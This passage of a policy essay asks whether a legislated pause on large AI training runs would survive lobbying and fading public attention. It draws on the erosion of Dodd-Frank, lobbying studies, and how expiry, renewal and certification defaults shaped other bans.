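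That distrust is the best argument that the coalition would hold. People who have fought a company over a data center may oppose whatever it asks for next, including an end to a pause. The 77-organization campaign offers some precedent, since groups with different concerns joined to stop a measure that most of the industry wanted. But distrust works better in a fight people have heard about than in a technical dispute about which training runs count.

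### Who would have a reason to act every day

Residents near data centers would still live with the noise and the electricity bills during a pause, so they would stay active, but mostly against the data centers themselves. Companies could still legally sell chatbots, so parents would have more reason to ask for age limits than to defend a cap on training. Unions would still bargain over the AI that employers already use. A pause would help their members by delaying more capable replacements, and a union that understood this could be a valuable ally, but it is hard to organize workers around jobs they haven't lost yet.

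Some artists might even want the pause to end. When companies train fewer models, authors who object to copying benefit, but those who have negotiated a license fee for each new model lose income. This second group could grow as licensing spreads.

Company researchers would be well placed to notice cheating, and those who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to report it, but many of them also own shares that would rise if the pause ended. Churches could keep making the moral argument for decades, but few have anyone who reads draft rules on computing power.

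That leaves the safety nonprofits, whose staff would be paid to watch the pause as long as donors kept giving. Groups that the pause created might join them later. If a company asked the regulator in the pause's third year to raise the compute threshold, those few specialists might be the only people on the public's side who noticed.

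## How attention fades after a crisis: the Dodd-Frank banking law, 2010 to 2018

By the third year of an AI pause, many of its supporters may have stopped paying attention to it. The third premise of the erosion argument is that this loss of attention weakens a rule even if nobody has changed their mind about it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is a good test because Congress passed it when Americans were furious with the banks and eased it eight years later, when few people were following bank regulation.

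### Why attention fades and who benefits

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about environmental policy. At first only experts and campaigners worry about a problem. Then a crisis alarms the public and makes people eager to solve it. Their interest declines as they learn what a solution would cost. Finally the issue enters what Downs, as quoted by the political scientist Matthew Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

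Downs thought an issue was most likely to follow this pattern when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, when its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is too dull to stay in the news. AI risk during a successful pause would probably meet all three conditions.

He also thought that agencies and programs created during the alarm often keep working after the public has moved on. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that organizational activity peaks with public concern or just after it. Supporters of a pause would therefore have a short time to set up whatever is meant to protect it later.

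Pepper Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied how companies use the public's inattention, mainly by looking at the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely follow takeover law, so political parties mostly left it alone and organized managers got the rules they wanted. He concluded in his last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue, whatever its opinion on it.

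Culpepper argues that managers win quiet fights because they have more capacity to lobby and because legislators defer to them, not because they donate to campaigns. If he's right, the AI industry's poor results in the 2026 elections are weak evidence of how it would do in a dispute over the definition of a training run. Mark Smith, cited in the journal American Affairs, found something similar when he examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, partly because the issues that unite business are often the ones voters notice.

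In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee combined the idea that public attention fades with Olson's theory of groups. After a crash, a political entrepreneur can organize the angry public long enough to pass a law. Then the anger subsides and the better-organized side regains its advantage. Regulators write rules hesitantly and enforce them weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts the law back. Coffee called this cycle the "regulatory sine curve".

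Coffee's later essay, *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), traces the pattern back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when Parliament banned the formation of companies without a charter. The ban lasted about a century. It is an awkward first example, because Parliament passed it a few months before the crash and, as Coffee notes, the South Sea Company supported it to keep out competitors. His next examples, the American securities and banking laws that followed the crash of 1929, stood largely untouched for about fifty years, while Dodd-Frank did so for a few years at most. The rules were eventually loosened in each case, but the time this took ranged from a few years to a century, and that timing is what matters most for an AI pause.

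### From the crash to the law

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the government rescued the insurer AIG to stop the panic from spreading. Congress soon approved $700 billion to support the financial system. The House later passed Dodd-Frank by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favor in each chamber. President Obama signed it in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed.

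The law put every bank with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. These banks had to hold more capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and more assets they could quickly turn into cash. They also had to write plans for their own orderly closure and undergo regular stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession.

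Other parts of the law applied more widely. The Volcker Rule barred banks from speculating in securities with their own money. A new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took over protecting borrowers. Section 956 told regulators to restrain bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks, which many people saw as a main cause of the crisis.

### Missed deadlines and early exceptions

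Most of these provisions had no effect until regulators wrote detailed rules, about 400 in all. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Wilmarth, 2013) reports that by June 2013 regulators had missed 175 of the 279 deadlines that had passed. The industry lobbied agencies to delay or soften their drafts, sued to overturn finished rules, and backed bills to freeze agency budgets or repeal parts of the law. Delay benefited the banks whatever its cause, but missed deadlines are imperfect evidence of lobbying, because some of the rules were very complicated and several agencies had to agree on them.

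Public attention faded even though people were still angry at the banks. Wilmarth cites a survey from the end of 2011 in which 56% of respondents agreed that the power of banks and other financial institutions was a major threat to the country. Wilmarth thinks attention faded partly because the government's rescue had worked. An AI pause that kept people safe could lose their attention in much the same way.

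The provision on bankers' bonuses failed without any vote to repeal it. In 2011 regulators proposed limits on executives' bonuses, but let each large bank's board decide which other employees could cause a serious loss, so a bank could have left out its star traders. The industry resisted even this version, and regulators never adopted it. A 2016 draft was tougher in some respects and would have delayed 60% of top executives' bonuses at the largest banks for four years. The Trump administration shelved it. Coffee considers this the most important defeat of all. Most of it happened under President Obama, who had signed the law.

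Coffee dates the turn towards deregulation to the JOBS Act of April 2012, which passed the Senate by 73 votes to 26 and the House by 380 to 41. Among other things, it exempted newly listed companies from having an outside auditor check their internal controls. That requirement came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to accounting scandals such as Enron's, so the JOBS Act is better evidence of a change of mood in Congress than of damage to Dodd-Frank.

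Congress made its first important cut to Dodd-Frank itself in December 2014, when it repealed most of the "swaps push-out" rule. The rule required banks with government-insured deposits to move some of their trading in swaps, a kind of financial contract, into separate companies. Citigroup's lobbyists had written much of the language for an earlier repeal bill. The House passed that bill in 2013 with 70 Democratic votes, but the Senate did not take it up. A year later, supporters attached the repeal to a spending bill that Congress needed to pass to keep the government open. The spending bill passed the House 219 to 206 and the Senate 56 to 40.

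This episode doesn't fit the theory of quiet politics perfectly. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the repeal on the Senate floor, and it was national news for several days. The attention wasn't enough to stop it, because legislators who disliked the repeal had to either accept it or risk a government shutdown. It also wasn't obvious that the repeal made banks more dangerous. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the crisis, had criticized the push-out rule in 2010, and banks had not yet had to comply with it.

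### The 2018 law

By 2018 many people in both parties, as well as Coffee, agreed that the $50 billion threshold was too low, since it covered regional banks whose failure would not have threatened the whole system. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised it in stages to $250 billion, which removed about two dozen banks from the strictest category. The Fed could still apply tougher standards to particular banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

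Economic growth justified only a small part of this change. If the threshold had grown in line with the US economy since 2010, it would have been about $70 billion in 2018.

The Senate passed the bill in March by 67 votes to 31. Sixteen Democrats and an independent who usually voted with them joined 50 Republicans, who could not have overcome a filibuster alone. Four of the Democrats, Joe Donnelly, Heidi Heitkamp, Jon Tester and Mark Warner, had negotiated the bill with the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, Mike Crapo. The House passed it in May by 258 to 159, with 33 Democrats in favor.

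Seven of the sixteen Democratic senators faced re-election that November in states Trump had won. They may have wanted to show they could work with Republicans. But three other Democrats in the same position voted no, so electoral fear explains only some of the support. The industry also offered these senators a cause they could be proud of, relief for small banks.

Small banks were ideal allies for larger ones. Nearly every congressional district had some, their managers knew local business owners, and nobody blamed them for the crisis. They also had real complaints, because they had to follow some of the same mortgage and reporting rules as giant banks with hundreds of lawyers. The bill eased those rules and exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule. Its supporters could describe it as help for community banks, although the higher threshold benefited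 only banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In Callander's terms, the small banks supplied the message and the coverage, and the larger ones supplied money.

From 2010 to 2018, the finance, insurance and real estate industries together reported spending roughly $500 million a year on federal lobbying. That is more than 15 times the rate at which OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent in the third quarter of 2026. However, the total includes lobbying on taxes, insurance, housing and many other issues, so it doesn't show how much the banks spent on Dodd-Frank.

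Some banks lobbied to raise the threshold before they reached it. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise it when his bank had only about $40 billion in assets. An AI developer approaching a compute threshold would have the same reason to lobby early.

Congress did not repeal Dodd-Frank outright. In 2017 the House passed a much more drastic bill without a single Democratic vote, but the Senate never took it up. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of partial loosening without repeal.

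### Regulators changed as well

Walter James, in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, doubts that lobbying and fading attention explain everything. He compared the regulation of banks and asset managers from 2008 to 2018, using documents and 17 interviews with officials. Bank regulators stayed strict until 2016, in places going further than Dodd-Frank or the international agreement on bank capital required, and began to relax in 2017. James attributes the shift mainly to a change in regulators' beliefs, as new people arrived and existing staff drew different lessons from experience, though he agrees that fading attention helped the industry.

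The asset managers are harder for the attention theory to explain. They faced fairly lax rules just after the crisis, when public anger was highest, and moderately strict ones from 2015, when the public had mostly lost interest. James's account also suggests that Wilmarth was too pessimistic in 2013, since many strict rules were still to come.

His two sectors aren't enough to show how much beliefs matter in general, but the timing suggests that they do matter. Public attention had been fading for years, while the change in who appointed the regulators came in 2017. A pause that lasted longer than a presidential term would face the same risk, even if public attention held up.

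### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB grew to about $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022. It held large amounts of long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after that, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. The government then protected all deposits, even the uninsured ones. The failure was the third-largest of any bank in US history, counting First Republic's a few weeks later.

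SVB was in the size range that Congress had released from automatic strict supervision in 2018, and people still argue about whether that contributed to its failure. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's own review, published in April 2023. It found that SVB's managers failed to control their risks, and that supervisors were slow to see the bank's weaknesses and too slow to make it fix them (Federal Reserve, 2023). Barr also concluded that the Fed's response to the 2018 law, together with a less assertive approach to supervision, had lowered standards. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) summarizes these findings.

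The case against the 2018 law is stronger for its looser requirements on cash-like assets than for its less frequent stress tests. More frequent tests might not have helped, because the Fed's main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, and SVB was losing money because they rose. But Barr's staff estimated that SVB would not have met the old requirements for cash-like assets in the months before it failed. The Fed was also responsible for some of the loosening, since the law had allowed it to keep tougher standards for banks of SVB's size. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, designed the 2019 rule that relaxed them.

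The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* pointed to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. A 2025 report from the Senate Homeland Security Committee criticized the auditor KPMG. These other explanations are compatible with Barr's, because a bank with more cash can survive more mistakes.

In 2026 the Fed released findings from a second review, commissioned from the consulting firm Starling. Michelle Bowman, who had become vice chair for supervision in 2025, said that staff knew or should have known about SVB's problems by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act wrongly. She also said that the 2018 law's mandate had not caused the delays in supervision (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). That claim concerns only the speed of supervision. Even if examiners would have been just as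 slow without the 2018 law, SVB might have survived longer, or avoided a run altogether, if it had been required to hold more cash.

Neither review came from a neutral party. Bowman voted for the 2019 rule. Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Quarles had chaired an earlier Starling report. The Fed did not release Starling's full findings on SVB when Bowman announced them. Barr had helped write Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official, so he also had a position to defend. According to the senators, the Fed's inspector general agreed with Barr that the 2019 rule contributed to the failure. Bad management seems to have been the main cause, and the looser rules probably made the failure more likely.

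Silicon Valley Bank's failure brought bank regulation back into the news, but not for long enough to produce stricter capital rules. Barr promised to revisit the requirements for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets, Bloomberg Law reported in *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *U.S. Chamber Letter to Federal Reserve Board on Holistic Capital Review* that he had no evidence for higher requirements. Later in 2023, regulators proposed rules they had been working on since before the failure, which would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%. In 2024 the Fed outlined a milder version that would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks. In March 2026 regulators withdrew the original proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel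 Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

### What has changed since 2025

Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to change the stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now publish its models and scenarios for comment every year and average each bank's results over two years. Publishing the models and scenarios makes the tests fairer, but also helps banks prepare for one particular scenario.

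The Fed is also drafting a proposal to raise many of its dollar thresholds and then adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth. In testimony on December 1, Bowman argued that fixed thresholds catch banks that have not become any riskier, and that some thresholds are four decades old (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Here too, the stated aim is mainly relief for small banks, but a review of the thresholds for large banks could ease requirements for six of them. Deutsche Bank's US business and American Express would be among the biggest beneficiaries, according to Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*.

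In June the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed simplifying the plans that big banks write for their own closure (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). Most of these changes don't need a vote in Congress, and a later section examines this route to weaker rules.

### What fell and what survived

| Provision of Dodd-Frank | What happened to it |
|---|---|
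| Stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets | Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018; the largest banks are still covered |
| Stress tests | Fewer banks face them every year, and the Fed will average two years' results |
| Volcker Rule | In force since 2015; regulators loosened it, and Congress exempted most small banks |
| Swaps push-out | Congress repealed most of it in 2014 |
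| Limits on bonuses | Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 and adopted neither |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Still exists, but Congress nearly halved the cap on its funding in 2025 |
| Clearing of standard swaps through central clearinghouses | Still in force |
| Government power to wind up a failing financial giant | Still in force |

Of these eight provisions, only the swaps push-out and the bonus limits are mostly gone. Four are weaker, and two are largely intact. A different list would give a different count, but Coffee himself wrote in 2018 that calling the law gutted would be an overstatement. By then, the largest banks had more than doubled their capital relative to their risks since early 2009. The surviving rules mostly apply to the biggest banks, whose failure would do the most harm.

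Sixteen years after Dodd-Frank passed, the banks have won many concessions but still operate under much tighter rules than they did in 2007, so the law's history doesn't show that an organized industry gets everything it wants.

The same amount of erosion might do far more damage to an AI pause. A bank that holds three-quarters of the capital it should is still much safer than one that holds none. But a pause that stops three of the four leading developers may achieve very little, because the fourth could build the system the pause was meant to prevent. Regulators can also correct a mistake by telling a bank to raise more capital, whereas nobody can be sure of undoing the release of a dangerous model.

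### Were the later changes corrections?

Roberta Romano's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* traces the law's high costs to its political origins. Romano is one of a group of scholars who think laws passed after a crash are usually bad, because legislators are in a hurry, don't yet understand what went wrong, and turn to proposals prepared before the crisis. On this view, easing the law later corrects these errors, and legislators should plan for it by writing in a review date. Fading public anger would then be useful, because it lets people who understand the subject repair the law.

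Coffee concedes part of this. Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements did cost small companies too much, and regulators and Congress soon relaxed them. But he replies that such flaws tend to disappear quickly, while the erosion continues beyond what was needed to correct them.

The $50 billion threshold supports both views. Nearly everybody agreed it was too low, so Romano's view explains why Congress raised it, but not why Congress chose $250 billion. Coffee pointed out in 2018 that Countrywide, the biggest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have been in the range Congress had just released. SVB, which was also in that range, failed less than five years later. A legislature that was only correcting a mistake would probably have been more careful with banks of that size.

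An AI pause would be vulnerable to Romano's criticism if a legislature adopted it in a panic. If a badly drafted pause stopped harmless work, such as some medical research, the industry could use that case to argue for loosening the rules, as banks did with the burden on small banks. Amending the pause to allow such work would be *justified relaxation*, but the same bill could also raise the compute threshold for the largest developers. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the initial threshold high enough that universities and small companies stay well below it.

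### Why Europe reversed less

In 2018 Coffee saw no similar retreat in the European Union. In the United States, one party can control Congress and the presidency, so lobbyists who win over its leaders can change the law. No party or politician has that much power in the EU, where winning over the French or German government is not enough. This made Europe slower both to adopt reforms after 2008 and to undo them.

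Coffee offered this as one possible explanation among several. Europe had arguably done less to begin with, so it had less to undo, and its politicians may have been distracted by Brexit. He also warned that the cycle there might just be late, and there are some signs of this. The European Commission has postponed part of the latest international capital rules more than once, partly because the United States had not adopted them.

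If Coffee is right, a pause under a treaty with many members would be harder to adopt and repeal than an American law. It might still weaken if one large member stopped enforcing it, since the others would worry about falling behind.

For the United States, Coffee proposed that a reform law should create a permanent body of experts to protect it from being weakened. The body, paid for by a levy on the industry, would comment publicly on every proposed change to the rules and could perhaps delay one for up to a year. The president would appoint the first members, who would then choose their own successors, so that a later administration couldn't fill the body with its allies. Coffee suggested people like Paul Volcker, the former Fed chairman, and Barney Frank, the congressman the Dodd-Frank law is partly named after.

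Frank's own record shows that a guardian's founding members can change their minds or their interests like anyone else. He joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015 and publicly supported a higher threshold, and Signature failed two days after SVB. But he wanted a much smaller increase than Congress enacted, so a body of people like him might still have slowed the rollback.

### How far the comparison applies to an AI pause

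A pause is simpler than Dodd-Frank, which gave banks about 400 rules to contest. A pause could rest on one number and a short list of definitions. Voters would also understand "end the pause" much better than a dispute over bank capital, so an open attempt at repeal would probably attract attention. But simplicity alone won't protect the number. Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold was a single figure in a famous law, and Congress raised it to $250 billion without much public protest.

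Dodd-Frank also left banks in business. It made them less profitable than they would otherwise have been, but it didn't forbid their main plan for growth. A pause would forbid the leading AI developers' main plan for growth, so they would have more reason to fight than the banks did. But they have far fewer local allies than the banks, which had thousands. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

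The largest difference between banking and an AI pause is that banks fail every few years, and each big failure puts regulation back in the news, while a pause that worked would bring no such reminders. This difference may matter less than it first appears, because regulators later withdrew the proposals that followed even SVB's spectacular failure. AI would also stay in the news during a pause, since existing models could still cause accidents, replace workers and use electricity. These stories would help only if voters connected them with the pause, and the polls described earlier leave that in doubt.

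A short pause might escape this kind of erosion, since Congress took almost four and a half years to repeal any important part of Dodd-Frank. But the Volcker Rule didn't take effect until July 2015, five years after Congress passed it. If a two-year pause depended on rules that took as long, it would expire three years before they took effect, and the industry wouldn't need to get anything repealed. A legislature that wanted a short pause to work would need to put the cap and its definitions in the law itself.

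## Whether lobbying wins, and what happens if nobody acts

Once a pause is law, companies that oppose it have to get the law changed, and most attempts to change federal policy fail. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years each. Nothing changed on 58 of them, and the side with more money won only about half the time. This is encouraging for defenders of an existing pause, provided the law keeps it in force when nobody acts.

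### How often money won

Stories about lobbying tend to feature the most scandalous and least typical cases. To get a fair sample, Baumgartner and colleagues picked organizations at random from federally required lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active ones. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue that had crossed their desk. The answers ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers who treat people in nursing homes. The researchers conducted more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 to work out who was on each side, then followed the issues to see what happened.

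| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

On issues where the two sides' budgets could be compared, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47% of the time. One reason the bigger spenders didn't win more often is that most fights were fairly even. Companies often had citizen groups as allies, and when one side mobilized, the other usually did too.

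One side was much richer than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. When the richer side defended existing policy, it succeeded on six issues out of seven. When the richer side wanted change, policy changed on five out of twelve, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. A fight over an AI pause could easily be this uneven, since AI companies could outspend the safety nonprofits many times over. Nineteen cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that money is more useful for blocking a policy change than for getting one.

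The president mattered much more than money. In the book's statistical model, existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing to change it, and a 29% chance when it was. Presidents may pick fights they expect to win, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, a president who opposed a pause would endanger it more than a large lobbying budget would.

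The sample probably includes too few fights that take place entirely inside an agency, where companies may do better. Whether lobbying wins also depends on how influence is defined. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) surveyed 312 participants in Swiss energy policy and found that money was associated with more influence on some measures but not on others. A few leading groups can matter even if the two sides' total spending cancels out, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). This could be important for AI, where a handful of companies do much of the lobbying.

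### Small effects that still pay

Companies may spend heavily on lobbying, even though it rarely changes the outcome, because the policies at stake are worth so much to them. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) studied 538 separate energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group of companies, so lobbying still earned a return of 137% to 152%.

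By the same logic, AI companies could sensibly lobby against a pause for years even with little hope of success. In the earlier invented example, ending the pause was worth $60 billion to six firms, so raising the odds of that by 0.05 percentage points would be worth $30 million to them.

Kang also estimated that one group with no opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to shift a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points. That is much cheaper than the $20 million per point in the invented example. But most energy provisions are obscure, and shifting the chances of a pause would probably cost far more.

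These estimates depend on a model because companies don't disclose how much they spend on each policy. Kang inferred the amounts by assuming that companies spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, and a model with that assumption will tend to find that lobbying pays. Kang acknowledged in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* that the model also leaves out environmental groups and doesn't measure how lobbyists change a bill's wording or keep a proposal off the agenda.

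Lobbying may have a much larger effect on a single bill with a lot at stake. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying cut a 2009 climate bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on it. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. A bill to create an AI pause would also face companies that expect to lose from it. The result applies less clearly to repealing a pause, because the companies would then be trying to change the law instead of stopping a change.

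### Why existing policy usually wins

Baumgartner and colleagues think existing policy already reflects the power of the rich. For decades American banks made student loans that the federal government guaranteed, so the banks collected the fees while taxpayers carried most of the risk. The banks had won that arrangement long before the study began and only had to keep it. A researcher who looked only at attempts to change the policy could miss most of the banks' influence.

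Then in 2010, a year after the book came out, Congress ended the guaranteed loans and had the government lend to students directly. The banks' defeat fits another pattern in the 98 issues. Policy seldom changed, but when it did, the change was significant twice as often as modest. This is a reason to doubt the prediction, based on Peltzman's model, that a government would loosen a pause a little at a time. Dodd-Frank fits Peltzman's model better, so a pause could plausibly be loosened either gradually or in one large change.

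AI companies currently benefit when Congress does not act. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so supporters of a pause will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current one ends in January 2027. If a pause became law, inaction would instead favor its supporters, because the companies would need both chambers and the president to repeal it, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

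But a new pause might benefit less than older policies do from already being in place. If old policies survive partly because they suit powerful groups, a pause passed in a moment of alarm would be more fragile, because it would suit those groups very badly. Something like this happened to the workplace rules on repetitive strain injuries that the Clinton administration issued in November 2000. Labor unions had wanted the rules for years, but business groups were furious, and in March 2001 a Republican Congress and a new president revoked the rules.

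Congress could move that fast because a 1996 law, the Congressional Review Act, lets a simple majority of the Senate cancel a recent agency rule. The vote was 56 to 44, too few to overcome a filibuster. Congress could cancel an AI pause the same way if an agency created it by regulation, but not if the pause were written into a statute.

### Four ways for a pause to end

The default outcome is what the law provides if nobody acts. With a *fixed expiry date*, the pause ends then unless the legislature extends it. For example, a 2025 Senate bill to test advanced AI would end its evaluation program after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. With *yearly renewal*, supporters must win a new vote every year to keep the pause.

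A pause could instead continue until a legislature acts. Senator Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop data center construction until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions, such as federal review of AI products before release, and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, but they would give voters a written standard for judging the repeal.

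Under the remaining design, the pause would *continue until an agency certifies safety*. It would stay in force if the agency did nothing, but to end it the companies would have to persuade only a few officials instead of a majority in Congress. The next section covers how far such officials might side with the industry.

Suppose a pause stays in force until it is repealed, and opponents have a 5% chance of repealing it each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Now suppose the pause lapses unless supporters win a renewal vote every year, and they have a 70% chance each time. Although they are favored in every vote, the pause has only a 17% chance of getting through all five. Supporters would need a 95% chance in each vote to raise that to 77%.

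The table below extends the example. It assumes that a pause with an expiry date runs for five years at a time, with a 70% chance of each extension, and that an agency has a 10% chance of certifying safety in any year. Every design except yearly renewal also has the 5% yearly risk of repeal.

| Design | If nobody acts | In force after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
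| Expiry every five years | Pause ends | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Yearly renewal | Pause ends | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Until a legislature acts | Pause continues | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Until an agency certifies safety | Pause continues | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The agency design looks worse than it is, because some of the certifications would be correct. A pause that ended because of a correct certification would have served its purpose. An expiry date five years away would have no effect on a two-year pause.

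The 5% may be too low. If policy on the 98 issues changed at a steady rate over the four years, the chance of change was about 12% a year, or 8% for significant change. A pause that continued by default would have a 66% chance of lasting five years at the 8% rate and a 53% chance at the 12% rate. These rates probably overstate the risk of repeal, though, because some of the changes made rules stricter.

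### When one year affects the next

A Congress that renewed a pause last year will probably renew it again, since most of its members are the same people. The arithmetic so far doesn't account for this, because it treats each year as independent of the last.

Suppose a pause is equally likely to have solid support, with a 95% chance of renewal each year, or shaky support, with a 45% chance. The average chance of passing the first vote is still 70%, but the chance of surviving five votes rises from 17% to 40%, because a pause that passes the first few votes probably has solid support. In the extreme case, where every later vote repeats the first, the chance is 70%. Yearly renewal is therefore less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests, but even in the extreme case the pause is less likely to survive than one that continues by default, which has a 77% chance.

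The risk of repeal could also change over time. If attention fades and the industry grows, as the erosion argument predicts, the yearly risk might start at 1% and rise by two percentage points a year. The pause would still have a 0.77 chance of lasting five years, but its chance of lasting ten would fall from 0.60 to 0.34. If the risk instead started at 9%, fell to 1% by the fifth year and stayed there, the chance of lasting ten years would be 0.73. So we may learn very little about a pause's next five years from its first five.

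Elections also make the risk uneven. Repeal might be almost impossible for four years, then quite likely once a president who opposed the pause took office with a Congress that agreed. A single 23% chance of repeal right after an election creates about the same risk over five years as a 5% chance every year. In that case, supporters would gain more from winning that election than from matching the industry's lobbying year by year.

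### Guns, embryos and offshore oil

The assault weapons ban that President Clinton signed in September 1994 is a rare chance to compare how one rule fares when congressional inaction preserves it and when inaction ends it. For ten years, it barred the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns and of magazines that held more than ten rounds. In March 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal it, but the Senate never took up the bill, so the ban survived.

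Inaction in Congress had saved the assault weapons ban in 1996, but in 2004 the ban would expire unless Congress renewed it. Polls found majority support for renewal, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gun companies from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the whole bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September.

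The ban's supporters also struggled to show that it had saved lives. A 2004 study for the Justice Department found that any effect of renewal on gun violence would probably be small, perhaps too small to measure. Supporters of an AI pause could have a similar problem when it expires, because they couldn't count any disasters it had prevented.

An expiry date can end a rule that almost nobody opposes. Until July 2023, a federal program required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the industry's main trade association wanted to keep it. But one senator objected to a quick vote, and the program lapsed.

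Yearly renewal has a better record than we would expect from the arithmetic. Since December 2015, a clause in the yearly spending law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use embryos with inheritable genetic changes. No such trial can legally start without the agency's permission, so the clause works as a ban. Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

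The clause lasts partly because Congress has to pass spending laws and usually starts from the previous year's text. Although supporters formally have to renew the clause every year, in practice it stays unless somebody removes it. Businesses have also done little to oppose it, since few had much money at stake in such trials.

Offshore oil is a tougher test because the industry is rich. In 1981 Congress put a clause in a spending law to block new drilling leases off part of the California coast. It renewed the clause 26 times and extended it to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. If each renewal had had an independent 70% chance of passing, the odds of 26 in a row would have been about 1 in 10,000. The clause had strong local defenders, including coastal politicians and tourism businesses, and it left existing wells alone. Congress let it lapse in 2008, after gasoline passed $4 a gallon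 and voters began to feel the cost of the ban themselves.

Congress couldn't simply copy either clause for AI. A spending law can stop an agency from issuing a permit, but companies don't currently need a permit to train a model. Congress would first have to create a licensing system. One sentence in a spending law could then stop the agency from issuing licenses, which would turn the system into a pause.

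In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission certified that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste, and the ban was still in force in 2025. Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983 but repealed it in 2016, although the country still had no permanent site for the waste. Neither law faced much pressure for much of that period, because new reactors were so expensive that few utilities wanted to build one.

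Military base closures show how a default can protect a diffuse interest from a concentrated one. Taxpayers each save a little when the government closes an unneeded base, while the town next to it may lose thousands of jobs. For about a decade before 1988, members of Congress prevented nearly all major closures. Then Congress set up independent commissions whose lists of closures would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. Congress rejected none of the five lists produced between 1988 and 2005. But a new round can't start unless Congress authorizes it. That default favors the towns, and Congress has refused to authorize another round since 2005.

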